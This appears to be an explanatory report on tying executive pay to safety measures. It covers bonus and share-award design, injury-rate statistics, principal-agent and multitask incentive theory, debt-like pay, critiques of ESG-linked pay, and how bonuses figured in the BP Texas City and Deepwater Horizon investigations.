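# Tying Executive Pay and Other Incentives to Safety: Evidence from Several Industries and Its Use for AI Developers

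## How executive pay works and where safety enters it

Executive pay is the money and shares that a company gives its most senior managers. At a large US company, it usually consists of a salary, an annual bonus and a long-term award of shares, and sometimes a pension. Companies in oil, mining, aviation, utilities, banking and software have made some of it depend on safety, security or quality, most often by tying part of the annual bonus to a measure such as the injury rate. Executives decide how much to spend on maintenance and how fast a project must finish, and companies hope these executives will take danger more seriously if an accident reduces their own pay. Depending on the terms of the contract, an explosion can cost a chief executive nothing or most of a year's pay.

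### The parts of pay and who sets them

The salary is fixed. The annual bonus is cash for one year's results, usually measured against a list of targets. Each target has a weight (the share of the bonus that depends on it), a threshold below which it pays nothing, and a maximum above which it pays no more. Executives tend to score in the upper part of that range. Suh, Womark and Gibbons (2025) found in *2025 Top 250 Annual Incentive Plan Report* that the median chief executive at the 250 largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of big US firms, received 120% of the target bonus for 2024.

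A long-term award consists of shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price, that the executive earns over several years. The executive earns some shares just by staying in the job, but receives others, called performance shares, only if the company meets targets, usually over three years. Tonello's *CEO and Executive Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* reports that 93% of S&P 500 companies now grant performance shares. Executives' supplementary pensions are often unsecured claims on the company, so they lose value if the firm fails and gain nothing from extra profit. Economists therefore call them debt-like pay.

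A group of directors called the compensation committee makes most decisions about executive pay. NYSE's *Text of the Proposed Rule Changes*, in force at the New York Stock Exchange since 2013, requires the committee's members to be independent, meaning they have no material relationship with the company. The committee sets the chief executive's goals, judges the results and decides the pay. It makes recommendations to the full board on other executives' pay and on bonus and share plans that need the board's approval. NYSE (2026) exempts companies in which one holder or group has more than half the votes, and the listing rules do not apply to private companies.

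Shareholders have less power over executive pay. They vote on it every one to three years, but the vote is advisory. Their main source of information is the proxy statement, the yearly document in which a listed company explains what it paid its top executives and why. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, regulates this explanation but not the amount paid, which the investor guide *Executive Compensation* describes as a business decision outside the agency's jurisdiction. In November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to reduce the number of executives covered from typically five or more to two, the chief executive and the finance chief, so the pay of an operations head would usually no longer be disclosed. The existing rules still apply for now, as Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes.

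Share awards are by far the largest part of chief executives' pay at big US companies. Associated Press' *How AP and Equilar calculated CEO pay* (2026) gives medians for 337 chief executives of S&P 500 companies in 2025: $1.3 million in salary, $2.7 million in cash bonus and $10.9 million in share awards. KSL's *Median pay for CEOs up nearly 6% in 2025* attributes the size of the share awards to shareholders' calls for pay that follows performance. Hylas and Sine (2025), in *Pulse on Pay*, add that companies have shaped these awards to suit big institutional investors and proxy advisers, which recommend how shareholders should vote.

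Safety targets mostly affect executives' bonuses, which are smaller than their long-term awards. Hodgson and Jones found in *What Companies Reward* that S&P 500 companies which mix financial and nonfinancial bonus targets, and disclose the weights, typically give the nonfinancial ones about 30%. Safety shares that 30% with customers, staffing and the board's other nonfinancial priorities. In energy and utilities, the nonfinancial share exceeds a third. Meridian's *Incentives Linked to ESG Metrics Among S&P 500 Companies* found that only 11% of the index used any environmental, social or governance (ESG) measure, the category that usually includes safety, in long-term awards.

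### One accident under six kinds of contract

A hypothetical chief executive has a salary of $1 million, a target bonus of $1.5 million and a share award of $10 million. Performance shares make up $6 million of the award, and the other $4 million requires only continued service. The executive receives none of the award before the third year. In November, an explosion at one of the company's plants kills two workers and injures ten. The company still meets every financial target exactly and, for simplicity, its share price does not change. Eighteen months later, investigators conclude that the executive had approved the maintenance cuts that led to the explosion.

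Suppose first that the contract has a *weighted target*, and 10% of the bonus depends on a year without deaths. If someone dies, the executive loses $150,000 and still collects the other $1.35 million. This is the usual arrangement for workplace safety. *ESG Performance Metrics in Executive Compensation Strategies* (2025) found that companies more commonly treat employee health and safety as a standalone measure than include it in a broader scorecard.

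A *modifier* adjusts the whole bonus after the committee has added up everything else. If a death takes 20% off a $1.5 million bonus, the loss is $300,000. The loss grows with the bonus, so it is largest when profits are high. In a boom year that doubled the payout to $3 million, the same 20% would cost $600,000.

With a *gate*, the company pays no bonus, or withholds a specified part of it, unless it meets a condition. If the gate requires zero deaths, a death costs this executive the full $1.5 million. That is severe, and if a death in January eliminates the bonus, the gate gives the executive no further reason to take care until the next year.

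A *condition on the long-term award* applies to a larger sum. If 20% of the performance shares depend on safety, an executive who fails the safety condition forfeits $1.2 million. The 20% is generous, because it is the median weight that Hodgson and Jones report for all nonfinancial measures combined, at the few S&P 500 companies that use them in long-term awards and disclose the split.

These four devices apply when the results come in, before anyone knows why the plant exploded. The other two let the committee act on what it learns later. *Deferral* means paying an award years after the executive earned it, and *malus* means cancelling pay that the company has awarded but not yet handed over. If the company holds back half the bonus for three years, the committee can still cancel $750,000 when the investigators report. If the malus clause also covers the shares, it can cancel $10.75 million.

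*Clawback* means recovering money that the executive has already received. A company that paid the whole bonus in cash could demand $1.5 million back if its policy covers safety failures. In the US, the SEC's Rule 10D-1 requires listed companies to claw back pay only when it was based on financial results that they later had to restate. The rule would not help here because an explosion does not require a company to restate its past results. Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026) notes that the November proposal would leave this requirement unchanged.

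| Device | Term in the invented contract | Loss | Share of $12.5 million total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted target | 10% of bonus depends on zero deaths | $150,000 | 1.2% |
| Modifier | A death cuts the bonus by 20% | $300,000 | 2.4% |
| Deferral with malus, bonus only | Half the bonus held for three years | up to $750,000 | 6% |
| Condition on long-term award | 20% of performance shares depend on safety | $1.2 million | 9.6% |
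| Gate | No bonus after a death | $1.5 million | 12% |
| Clawback | Policy covers safety failures | up to $1.5 million | 12% |
| Deferral with malus, bonus and shares | As above, plus all undelivered shares | up to $10.75 million | 86% |

The "up to" figures in that table are maximums, and executives may lose less. Malus and clawback usually need a decision by the committee, whose members may have worked with the executive for years, and clawback may also need a lawsuit. According to Meridian, most ESG measures have no separate weight, and the committee considers them as part of a broader judgement, so nobody outside can tell how much an accident reduced an executive's pay.

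Ordinary movements in the share price can change the value of this executive's share award by more than the $150,000 at stake in the weighted safety target. A 2% rise adds $200,000, and a 10% fall takes away $1 million. If investors mark the shares down after an explosion, the executive may therefore lose far more from the share award than from the safety target. But if postponing maintenance lifts the share price in the meantime, the executive gains from that too.

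### What companies count

The usual measure of workplace safety is the recordable injury rate. In the United States, a case is recordable if it involves death, loss of consciousness, medical treatment beyond first aid, days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. The company multiplies the number of cases by 200,000 and divides by the hours its staff worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm’s Incidence Rate for Safety Management* explains that 100 full-time employees work 200,000 hours in a year, so 7 cases in 400,000 hours give a rate of roughly 3.5 cases per 100 workers. EHS Daily Advisor's *Incentivizing Safety*, reporting on a study of S&P 500 pay as of 2013, described this rate as the most frequently named safety metric.

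Companies count deaths separately, and other measures depend on the hazards of the business. Refiners and chemical makers count process safety events, meaning fires, explosions and unplanned releases of dangerous material. A manufacturer can count defects that reach customers, and a software firm can count security breaches. However, pay committees more often judge cybersecurity as part of an individual executive's performance. Microsoft has made security a factor in its leaders' pay.

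All of these are *lagging indicators*, which record harm that has already happened. *Leading indicators* record precautions, such as overdue inspections, repaired alarms or completed drills. ASSP's *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026), from a US association of safety professionals, discusses one example, in which assessors check the controls on high-energy hazards. Leading indicators give earlier warning and more events to count, but they can reward activity for its own sake. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* describes the same problem in incentives for AI adoption. About 2% of roughly 2,500 US public companies had included AI in executive incentives by 2026, mostly to reward adoption, and a target for deploying tools can pay out even if hardly anyone uses them.

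The recordable rate is also noisy. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2020), Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues treated each hour of work as having a small, independent chance of injury and calculated how much the rate would vary by chance alone. In their example, one company has 7 cases in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, and another has 24 cases in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. The two records are statistically indistinguishable even though the first rate is nearly twice the second, with 95% ranges of 0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19. Using injury data from ten construction companies, they also estimated that 96–98% of the variation was random, and concluded that firms that evaluate performance on the rate are probably rewarding luck.

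That conclusion is strongest for small firms and short periods. If the invented company had 20,000 full-time workers, who together worked 40 million hours a year, and 160 recordable cases, its rate would be 0.80. The same formula gives a range of about 0.69 to 0.93, which is narrow enough to reveal a large change but too wide to detect the usual bonus target of a few percent improvement on last year.

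### Why a good injury record says little about an explosion

The explosion adds 12 cases to the company's 160, which raises the recordable rate from 0.80 to 0.86. If the weighted target depends on this rate instead of deaths, and the committee set it at 0.90, the executive receives the entire safety bonus for a year in which the explosion killed two people.

Safety engineers distinguish personal safety, which means preventing falls, cuts and strains, from process safety, which means preventing rare, large failures. These injuries and failures have different causes, so gloves, handrails and tidy floors reduce everyday injuries but do nothing about a corroded pipe or a broken level gauge. Hallowell and colleagues found no association between the recordable injury rate and deaths, though deaths are so rare that a statistical test could easily miss a modest link.

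The best-known case is BP's refinery at Texas City, where an explosion on March 23, 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had been getting better at preventing everyday injuries. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the review panel said BP misread those improving figures. According to a Department of Energy summary (2007), this gave the company a false sense of confidence that it was dealing with process risks.

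Counting explosions directly does not solve this, because there are too few of them. A plant with a 1% chance of a major explosion each year has a 90% chance of getting through a decade without one. A plant with five times that risk still has a 60% chance. An executive could run either plant for a whole career without an explosion and collect every bonus. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned that a long period without accidents may itself make people complacent.

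### What the evidence has to settle

If a company ties executive pay to its injury rate and the rate falls, the executives may have changed how the company works, for example by repairing equipment sooner or letting a project run late. Or the work may be as dangerous as before, with fewer injuries recorded. Exponent (2023), an engineering consultancy, lists underreporting and "case management" among the weaknesses of the recordable injury rate. Case management can mean steering an injured worker towards treatment that keeps the case out of the injury record. A third possibility is that little changed, and the target mainly served to show investors, staff and regulators that the board cares about safety.

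Payout figures weakly support that last reading. HR Brew's *Over 75% of S&P 500 companies in the US tie executive incentive* (2025) reports a finding by the consultancy WTW that ESG targets pay out at a rate about 10% higher than financial targets. This made some investors suspect that boards set the ESG targets too low, but payouts would also be high if companies had really improved.

Deaths and explosions are more useful than minor injuries for judging whether a pay plan improves safety, because they are hard to hide. If minor injuries fall after a company changes its pay plan but serious ones do not, underreporting is the first explanation to check. If the safety portion pays out in full every year, including years with a fatal accident, the executive seems to have had little pay at risk. Injury rates can also fall for other reasons, such as better equipment or a shift into less dangerous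 work, so a fall at one company is weak evidence without a comparison to similar companies that did not change their pay plans.

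## What economic theory says about paying for safety

Shareholders cannot see which repairs a chief executive postpones. They have to judge the executive's care from profits, injury counts and, very rarely, an explosion. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (the shareholders, or the board acting for them) pays an agent (the executive) for work that the principal cannot fully observe. Moral hazard is the agent's temptation to take less care than the principal would like.

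### Which measures belong in a contract

A board that could observe every decision would not need a safety bonus, because it could penalise shortcuts directly. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, studied the case where full observation is impossible or too expensive and pay already depends on the final result. He proved that pay should also depend on an imperfect sign of what the agent did whenever that sign carries information about the agent's effort that the result does not already contain. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

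Suppose a refinery earns $500 million. The executive may have run it well, or may have skipped $30 million of maintenance. The board cannot tell which from profit alone, but a count of overdue inspections can help, so the count belongs in the executive's contract. A stock analyst's estimate of the same profit should be left out, because it only repeats the profit with extra error and would make the executive's pay depend more on luck. The principle also allows some measures that the executive cannot influence. If a heatwave raises injuries at every refinery in the region, rivals' injury rates help the board separate the effect of the weather from the effect of the executive's decisions.

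Even the recordable injury rate passes this test, because the small part of its variation that is not chance still gives the board some information. A measure that passes belongs in the contract, but a very noisy one should get very little weight. Holmstrom's proof also uses a technical shortcut, checking only whether the agent would gain from slightly more or slightly less effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) supplies a condition for cases in which the agent might prefer a completely different course, such as skipping a whole maintenance shutdown.

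### Why a weak safety measure argues for weaker output bonuses

Executives have more than one task, and this complicates matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an agent who divides effort among several tasks, some of them easier to measure than others. With two tasks, the contract is:

pay = a + b1 × (output measure) + b2 × (safety measure)

Here a is a fixed salary, and b1 and b2 are the rates at which the company pays for each measure. Each measure equals the executive's effort on that task plus a random error. The executive increases each kind of effort until the burden of one more unit equals the pay for it. The board anticipates this and picks the rates that maximise the value of the effort minus the executive's burden and a risk premium. The premium is the extra pay a cautious executive wants when luck can affect total pay.

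If the two tasks do not interfere with each other, the board can set each rate separately:

b = B / (1 + r × c × σ²)

B is what another unit of effort is worth to the company, r is the executive's dislike of risk, c is how quickly effort gets harder, and σ² is the variance of the error. More noise means a lower rate, so a noisy safety measure gives a small b2 and leaves b1 unchanged.

That changes once the tasks compete. Time and money that go into raising throughput cannot also go into inspections, so effort on output makes effort on safety costlier. Write C12 for this effect, and C11 and C22 for how quickly each kind of effort gets harder on its own. If the company has no safety measure at all, the best rate for output becomes:

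b1 = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / (1 + r × σ1² × (C11 − C12²/C22))

The numerator is the value of output minus the value of the safety effort that output crowds out. The board cannot pay for safety directly, so it can get more safety only by making output less rewarding.

In an invented example, a unit of effort on either output or safety is worth $1 to the company, and the board measures output without error. Each unit of effort on one task adds $0.50 to the executive's cost of a further unit on the other, and the executive would take some care even without a bonus. With effort t1 on output and t2 on safety, the executive's total cost is ½t1² + ½t2² + ½t1t2 − ½t2. The best bonus rates, b1 for output and b2 for safety, then satisfy 1 − b1 = 0.5 × (1 − b2). For every dollar by which the safety rate falls short of safety's full value, the output rate should fall 50 cents short of output's full value.

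| Noise in safety measure (r × σ²) | Best safety rate, b2 | Best output rate, b1 | Safety effort at these rates | Safety effort if b1 stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| No usable measure | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the executive puts no effort into safety if the board leaves the pay rate for output at 1. Halving the rate cuts effort on output from 1 to 0.33 and raises effort on safety from 0 to 0.33. Output falls, but the joint gain to the company and the executive rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

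Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed that if an agent can move a single pool of attention freely between tasks, and the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage, even for an agent who does not mind risk. In their example, a homeowner can easily check whether a builder finished on time, but a bonus for punctuality would draw the builder away from courtesy and attention to detail.

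The result depends on people doing some careful work without a bonus for it, and on the tasks competing. If C12 is negative, so that work on output makes safety easier, the same formula gives a higher bonus rate for output. Managers who say that a well-maintained plant is also a productive plant are in effect claiming that C12 is negative. They are probably right over ten years, but they may well be wrong over the single year that a bonus covers, because postponing a maintenance shutdown raises output and usually nothing breaks.

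Companies can also change the job instead of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong rewards, and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with weaker ones. On that logic, a company would give its head of process safety a salary and no profit bonus. Rules can also replace some rewards. For example, a ban on running equipment past its inspection date reduces the need for a safety bonus.

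The evidence for the model comes from ordinary business. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while the managers of near-identical restaurants owned by the chain typically had no explicit incentive pay. This fits the model, because a franchisee who neglects the restaurant also bears the loss in its long-term value. The comparison does not test safety pay, and nobody has measured C12 for a refinery, so the model is more useful for deciding whether a board should raise or lower bonuses than for deciding by how much.

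### Measures that reward the wrong work

Paying people on a precise measure can still reward the wrong thing. The management scholar Steven Kerr gave this problem its best-known name in a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples was the university that hopes for good teaching but rewards research. The economist George Baker published a formal model of the problem in 1992. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, the agent responds to a proxy that rises with the principal's true goal in some situations but not in others. The agent then puts effort into the wrong situations, so the principal does best to weaken the incentive, even if the agent does not mind risk.

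A company can reduce noise in a safety measure by counting more hours or more years, but extra data does not correct a measure that rewards the wrong work. Suppose $1 million spent on handrails prevents ten recordable injuries a year, while the same amount spent on pipe inspections prevents none this year but halves the chance of an explosion. An executive whose bonus depends on the injury rate will spend the money on handrails.

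Tampering with a measure may be the easiest way to improve it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who, in 1989, passed test answers to students to improve a performance rating. They note that when agents can manipulate a measure, the principal should set the reward by weighing the real work it encourages against the effort wasted on manipulation. Leaving an injury out of the log takes little effort, which is a reason to give the injury rate a small weight in executive pay, or to have someone outside the executive's control keep the log.

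### Paying for events that almost never happen

Holmstrom and Milgrom considered their model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, in work where results build up from steady effort, which explosions do not. Suppose a shortcut, such as running a unit past its inspection date, raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.5% to 1%, and the contract takes $1 million from the executive if one happens. The added risk costs the executive an expected $5,000 a year (0.005 × $1 million), so the shortcut raises the executive's expected pay if it adds more than that to the annual bonus.

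Larger penalties help less than one might expect. Even under the harshest contract in the earlier example, which puts $10.75 million at stake, the expected penalty for this shortcut is only $53,750 a year. A 2% rise in the share price would earn the same executive almost four times as much.

Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2010) give the general rule in *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard*. An executive's loss from an accident must be at least the yearly gain from shirking divided by the amount shirking adds to the yearly risk of an accident. If a shortcut is worth $50,000 a year to the executive and adds half a percentage point to that risk, the penalty must be at least $10 million. If it adds only a tenth of a percentage point, the penalty must be at least $50 million.

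As with the two plants described earlier, a clean record is weak evidence that an executive was careful. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 95% if the executive takes care and about 90% if the executive takes the shortcut. A board that initially thought care and the shortcut equally likely would, after ten such years, put the chance that the executive had been careful at 51%. A catastrophe is more informative, since it doubles the odds that the executive took the shortcut. But if half of all executives take such shortcuts, a third of those who lose their pay after a catastrophe will have been careful.

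Inspections allow smaller penalties to deter shortcuts. If an auditor has an even chance of catching the shortcut in any year, a $100,000 penalty has an expected cost of $50,000, the same as a $10 million penalty that applies only after a catastrophe. This is an application of Holmstrom's principle, and it gives boards a good reason to use leading indicators for rare disasters. However, the multitask problem returns, because executives may attend to what the auditors check and neglect the rest.

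### When the harm is larger than the firm

Owners, like executives, may be tempted to take too much risk. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion could cause $10 billion of harm. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. If a shortcut raises the yearly risk of that harm by half a percentage point, the expected cost is $50 million a year to society (0.005 × $10 billion) but only $5 million to the owners (0.005 × $1 billion). If the shortcut also saves the firm $20 million a year, the owners gain $15 million on balance and society as a whole loses $30 million. An executive who owns shares gains along with the other owners. Share awards are usually meant to align executives with shareholders, which does not fix this problem and may make it worse.

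Biais and colleagues built their model around this limit. They point out that the damage from large accidents often exceeds both the manager's wealth and the firm's net worth, so neither can pay for all of it. An oil spill can devastate a coast with little direct effect on the oil company's manager.

Borrowing creates a similar gap inside the firm. Suppose another firm has assets of 1,000 and debts of 800. It can take a gamble that is equally likely to add 300 to its assets or remove 400, for an average loss of 50.

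| | No gamble | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Average with gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of assets | 1,000 | 1,300 | 600 | 950 |
| Lenders receive | 800 | 800 | 600 | 700 |
| Shareholders keep | 200 | 500 | 0 | 250 |
| Options to buy all the shares for 200 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 150 |

The shareholders gain 50 on average from a bad gamble because the lenders lose 100. Stock options give executives an even stronger incentive to gamble, because in this case the options end up worth something only if the firm gambles and wins.

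Banks borrow far more heavily than most firms. Bebchuk and Spamann (2010), in *Regulating Bankers' Pay*, argued that share awards therefore give bank executives a "highly levered bet" on the value of the bank's assets. They distinguished this problem from the usual complaint that bonuses reward short-term results. Requiring an executive to hold shares for ten years gives them a reason to care about the bank's value in the tenth year, but not about losses that fall on depositors or taxpayers.

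### Giving executives a share in the lenders' losses

One remedy, proposed in a 2009 New York Times article reposted by The Shareholder Forum (2009), is to give bank executives a fixed percentage of the combined value of the common shares, preferred shares and bonds. An executive with 1% of the shares would take the gamble above, because that stake rises from 2 to 2.5 on average. If the executive also holds 1% of the debt, the combined stake falls from 10 to 9.5, a drop equal to 1% of the firm's loss, and the executive would turn the gamble down.

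Edmans and Liu (2011), in *Inside Debt*, developed a theory of debt-like pay, called inside debt because the firm owes it to its own managers. Earlier economists had suggested a bonus for keeping the firm solvent, but executives lose such a bonus in any bankruptcy, however bad. An executive who holds debt recovers more if the failing firm has more left, which gives them a reason to limit the damage even when failure looks likely. In a summary that Small (2010) posted on a Harvard Law School forum, Edmans and Liu wrote that economists had neglected the subject because they had long believed that chief executives held no debt in their own firms. In 2007, new US disclosure rules showed that many held a lot, and some held more debt than equity.

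Edmans and Liu usually favour giving executives a larger percentage of the firm's equity than of its debt, because shares give them a stronger reason to work hard. The exceptions are when bankruptcy is likely or when effort does a great deal to preserve the firm's value in bankruptcy. An article in City AM gives the example of a firm financed with 60% equity and 40% debt, whose chief executive might best receive 80% equity and 20% debt. A smaller percentage of debt can be enough to deter the gamble above, since an executive with 1% of the shares gains 0.5 from it but would lose more than that on any holding above 0.5% of the debt.

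In practice, not all pensions and deferred pay behave like debt. *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts* notes that the pension plans covering ordinary staff are partly funded and secured, and that executives may be able to invest deferred pay in shares or withdraw it before retirement. The model in *Abandon ship* predicts that managers will loosen the link between their debt-like pay and the company's shares in bad times, and that those who do will take more risk.

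In *The Uneasy Case for Deferring Banker Pay*, Chason (2013) doubted that deferring pay would work at banks. Bankruptcy may be too remote to change anyone's behaviour, especially if governments routinely rescue banks and their lenders. Deferred pay held as debt also earns a low return, so bankers might take bigger gambles to make up for it. And a banker who would lose everything if regulators closed the bank has a reason to lobby for a bailout instead of cooperating with them.

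Debt-like pay also gives executives no reason to avoid harm to outsiders beyond what the firm is worth. If a firm worth 1,000 causes harm of 10,000, its shareholders and lenders together lose at most 1,000. An executive who holds both shares and debt in the firm still has no financial reason to care about the other 9,000.

### Holding pay back

Deferring pay increases the amount an executive can lose and allows more time to discover hidden damage. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) recommended that bank executives receive all their incentive pay in shares and options that they cannot cash in until two to four years after leaving. Bebchuk (2009) preferred a fixed date, such as seven years after the executive earns the shares, so that executives cannot get the money sooner by leaving earlier. Neither arrangement deters much when the firm is close to failure, because an executive whose shares are nearly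 worthless has little left to lose. A fixed period can also be too short. A seven-year delay would not deter an executive from neglecting a pipe that takes eight years to burst.

In the contract that Biais and colleagues derived, the manager is paid only after a long enough period without a loss. During that period, a sum builds up that the manager would forfeit in an accident. When a loss occurs, payments stop until the manager has built up a record again. After several losses, the manager may have too little left to forfeit. The contract then requires the firm to shrink, because the manager of a smaller operation gains less from skimping on safety.

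Suppose the manager of a full-sized firm expects $10 million in future pay, and ensuring care requires a penalty of $6 million per accident. After one accident, $4 million remains, which cannot cover a second penalty. If the penalty needed is proportional to the firm's size, the firm has to shrink by a third for $4 million to be enough.

Biais and colleagues suggested that regulators could apply this approach to banks by limiting a bank's size according to its record and basing managers' pay on long-term results. Their model assumes that only this manager can run the project and that both sides can commit to the contract permanently. But listed companies replace their chief executives, and a board may be reluctant to close a third of the company's plants after an accident.

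### The case against pay tied to social goals

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, argued that companies should not expand pay tied to environmental and social goals, including workplace safety. They read the 2021 proxy statements of 97 large US companies in the S&P 100. Of these, 52.6% tied some of the chief executive's pay to such goals, almost always through the annual bonus. Only about a quarter of those companies disclosed how much pay depended on the goals, and the share was mostly between 1.5% and 3% of total pay.

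Their argument starts from the claim that a company affects people in more ways than any pay plan can list. Many companies in the survey rewarded fewer work accidents, for example, but none rewarded the chief executive for raising wages or making jobs more secure. They add Holmstrom and Milgrom's premise that rewards for what a company can measure draw effort away from what it cannot. Adding more targets does not solve this, because some of the missing items are hard to measure. Executives may also meet a target without doing any good. A company can raise its average pay by outsourcing its worst-paid jobs, and it could similarly lower its injury rate by giving dangerous work to contractors whose injuries the rate does not count.

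Chief executives also influence the boards that set their pay and targets, so outsiders need to be able to check that a target was demanding. Bebchuk and Tallarita asked whether each company set a clear and objective goal, disclosed the result, and gave enough context to judge it. Only Exelon, an electricity company, passed all three tests, with targets for the frequency and length of power cuts. Duke Energy came close on safety. It disclosed a target of 0.37 injuries per 100 employees and a result of 0.33, and said that the target matched the 90th percentile of its peers, but it failed because it did not give its starting injury rate. Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that these goals probably serve executives by adding pay that depends little on performance.

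Kay, Kesner and Oglesby, whose firm advises companies on pay, disagreed in *ESG Incentives and Executives* (2022). They found that executives hit ESG goals somewhat less often than financial ones, so adding ESG goals to a bonus with a fixed maximum could reduce pay. Bebchuk and Tallarita replied that the goals might make a higher maximum look acceptable. WTW's finding that ESG targets pay out more generously than financial ones also counts against the consultants' argument.

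Another reply, in a ProMarket article, is that the effect of adding a social goal depends on whether the company also changes its financial incentives. If it weakens them, managers may have more room to pursue the goal even if the company measures it badly. This fits the multitasking model, in which a profit bonus also draws effort away from whatever the company cannot measure. Removing a poor safety target but keeping a strong profit bonus would not solve that problem.

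The objection about disclosure is weaker for safety than for most social goals, because injuries and leaks can be counted. Only five of the 31 companies that mentioned diversity named a specific goal, whereas Duke Energy could have met the third test by adding the previous year's rate. The objection about narrow measures is harder to answer, because a company can fully disclose its injury rate and still reward the wrong kind of safety.

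## What accident investigations found about bonuses

Companies rarely publish the bonus plans of refinery managers and drilling engineers, but after a disaster, investigators can obtain these plans and interview the people who worked under them. At BP's Texas City refinery and on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, they found bonuses that rewarded low costs and few everyday injuries but did little or nothing to reward preventing explosions. The investigators mostly did not claim that the bonuses helped cause the explosions, which is much harder to show.

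### Texas City, 2005

BP paid bonuses at the refinery under its group-wide Variable Pay Plan, and refining executives in London approved the payouts. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), 50% of the bonus depended on measures of "cost leadership" and 10% on safety. For 2003–2004, the only safety measure was a recordable injury rate that excluded deaths.

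Senior managers also had personal performance contracts, which affected their annual bonuses. Financial results and cost cuts carried the most weight in these contracts. Health, safety and the environment together typically carried less than 20%, and the safety items were deaths, injuries, days off work and vehicle accidents. None concerned process safety, although the refinery's process safety group tracked equipment inspections, relief valve tests and the completion of safety actions. BP put none of these measures into a contract or a bonus plan, though under Holmstrom's informativeness principle it should have. The plan also gave the people who decided on maintenance a reason to avoid it, since replacing corroded pipes would probably have worsened the cost measures that determined half their bonus.

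The injury rate improved while the plant's condition got worse. In 2002, an internal study described personal safety at the refinery as excellent but warned of a possible major accident, after more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years. In March 2004, a furnace pipe burst and caused a $30 million fire, and in May a contractor died in a fall inside a tower. In July, site managers told the head of BP's refining division that their injury rate was the "best ever", and presented a new goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25%. Two more workers died of burns in September. In March 2005, workers restarted a unit even though managers knew that a level transmitter, a sight glass and a pressure valve on one of its towers were faulty. The tower overfilled, and the escaping liquid formed a vapour cloud that exploded.

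The most direct evidence about incentives comes from the BP team that investigated the furnace fire, a year before the explosion. Its members were insiders, including the refinery's maintenance manager, and they wrote without knowing that the explosion would happen. They reported that "the incentives used in this workplace may encourage hiding mistakes." They may have meant more than bonuses, since they also described intimidation to meet schedules and budgets.

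The U.S. Chemical Safety Board listed the bonus plan among several factors that "reflected" BP's lack of attention to major accidents, alongside industry benchmarking and programmes to correct workers' behaviour. That makes the bonus look more like a symptom than a cause. Managers were also under orders to save money. In 1999, the head of the refining division gave his executives a target of cutting costs by 25%, which he called a directive. Maintenance spending at Texas City had already been falling for years, including before BP's merger with Amoco. The bonus plan may have made managers more willing to cut, but they would have faced heavy pressure to do so without it. They still had some choice. One refinery manager considered the 25% cut unsafe and refused to make all of it, while Texas City came close to the full target.

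At the Board's urging, BP also formed and funded the independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Its first recommendation, reproduced in Brazier's *BP Baker Panel Report* (2007), was that BP's corporate management provide effective leadership on process safety and set appropriate goals for it. Such goals could affect pay at BP because its performance contracts turned corporate plans into targets for individual managers. The panel also asked BP to hire an independent monitor who would report to BP's board for at least five years. According to SafetyNow's *Oil Safety Culture Lessons from the BP Disaster*, the panel also asked BP to help the industry agree on leading and lagging indicators of process safety.

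CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported that the panel found no evidence that BP had intentionally skimped on safety to cut costs, while the Board blamed "drastic cost-cutting". Both could be right, since managers can cut maintenance too far without meaning to make a plant dangerous. The panel's finding counts against the idea that bonuses led managers to knowingly trade safety for money, but it does not rule out that the bonus plan influenced what they focused on. The panel was also not the right body to settle the matter because, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) noted, finding the root causes of the explosion was not the panel's job.

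### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 people. Nine of them worked for Transocean, the contractor that ran the rig for BP. Both companies' pay plans drew attention.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) examined the performance contracts of BP employees at several levels who had some connection with the well. As at Texas City, the contracts included injury rates and days off work. Most of the other safety items concerned compliance, such as completing training, and set no goals for improving process safety. BP's Gulf of Mexico unit counted its leaks and gas releases, but its 2009 figures had no entries for overdue inspections or completed reviews of major accident risks.

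The cost targets were more demanding. BP's vice president for drilling told the investigators that his contract contained several goals for containing costs but no matching goals for process safety, and that cost cuts took about 10% off the 2009 operating budget. BP did not give the investigators this contract, so they relied on his description. A former vice president testified that he had "slashed hundreds of millions of costs" while increasing production, but he also told the investigators that he had tried to stop leaders from pressuring well-site supervisors. EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon*, an article on an official inquiry into the blowout, adds that the well was $58 million over budget and reports testimony suggesting that BP considered cost savings when it evaluated the leader of the wells team.

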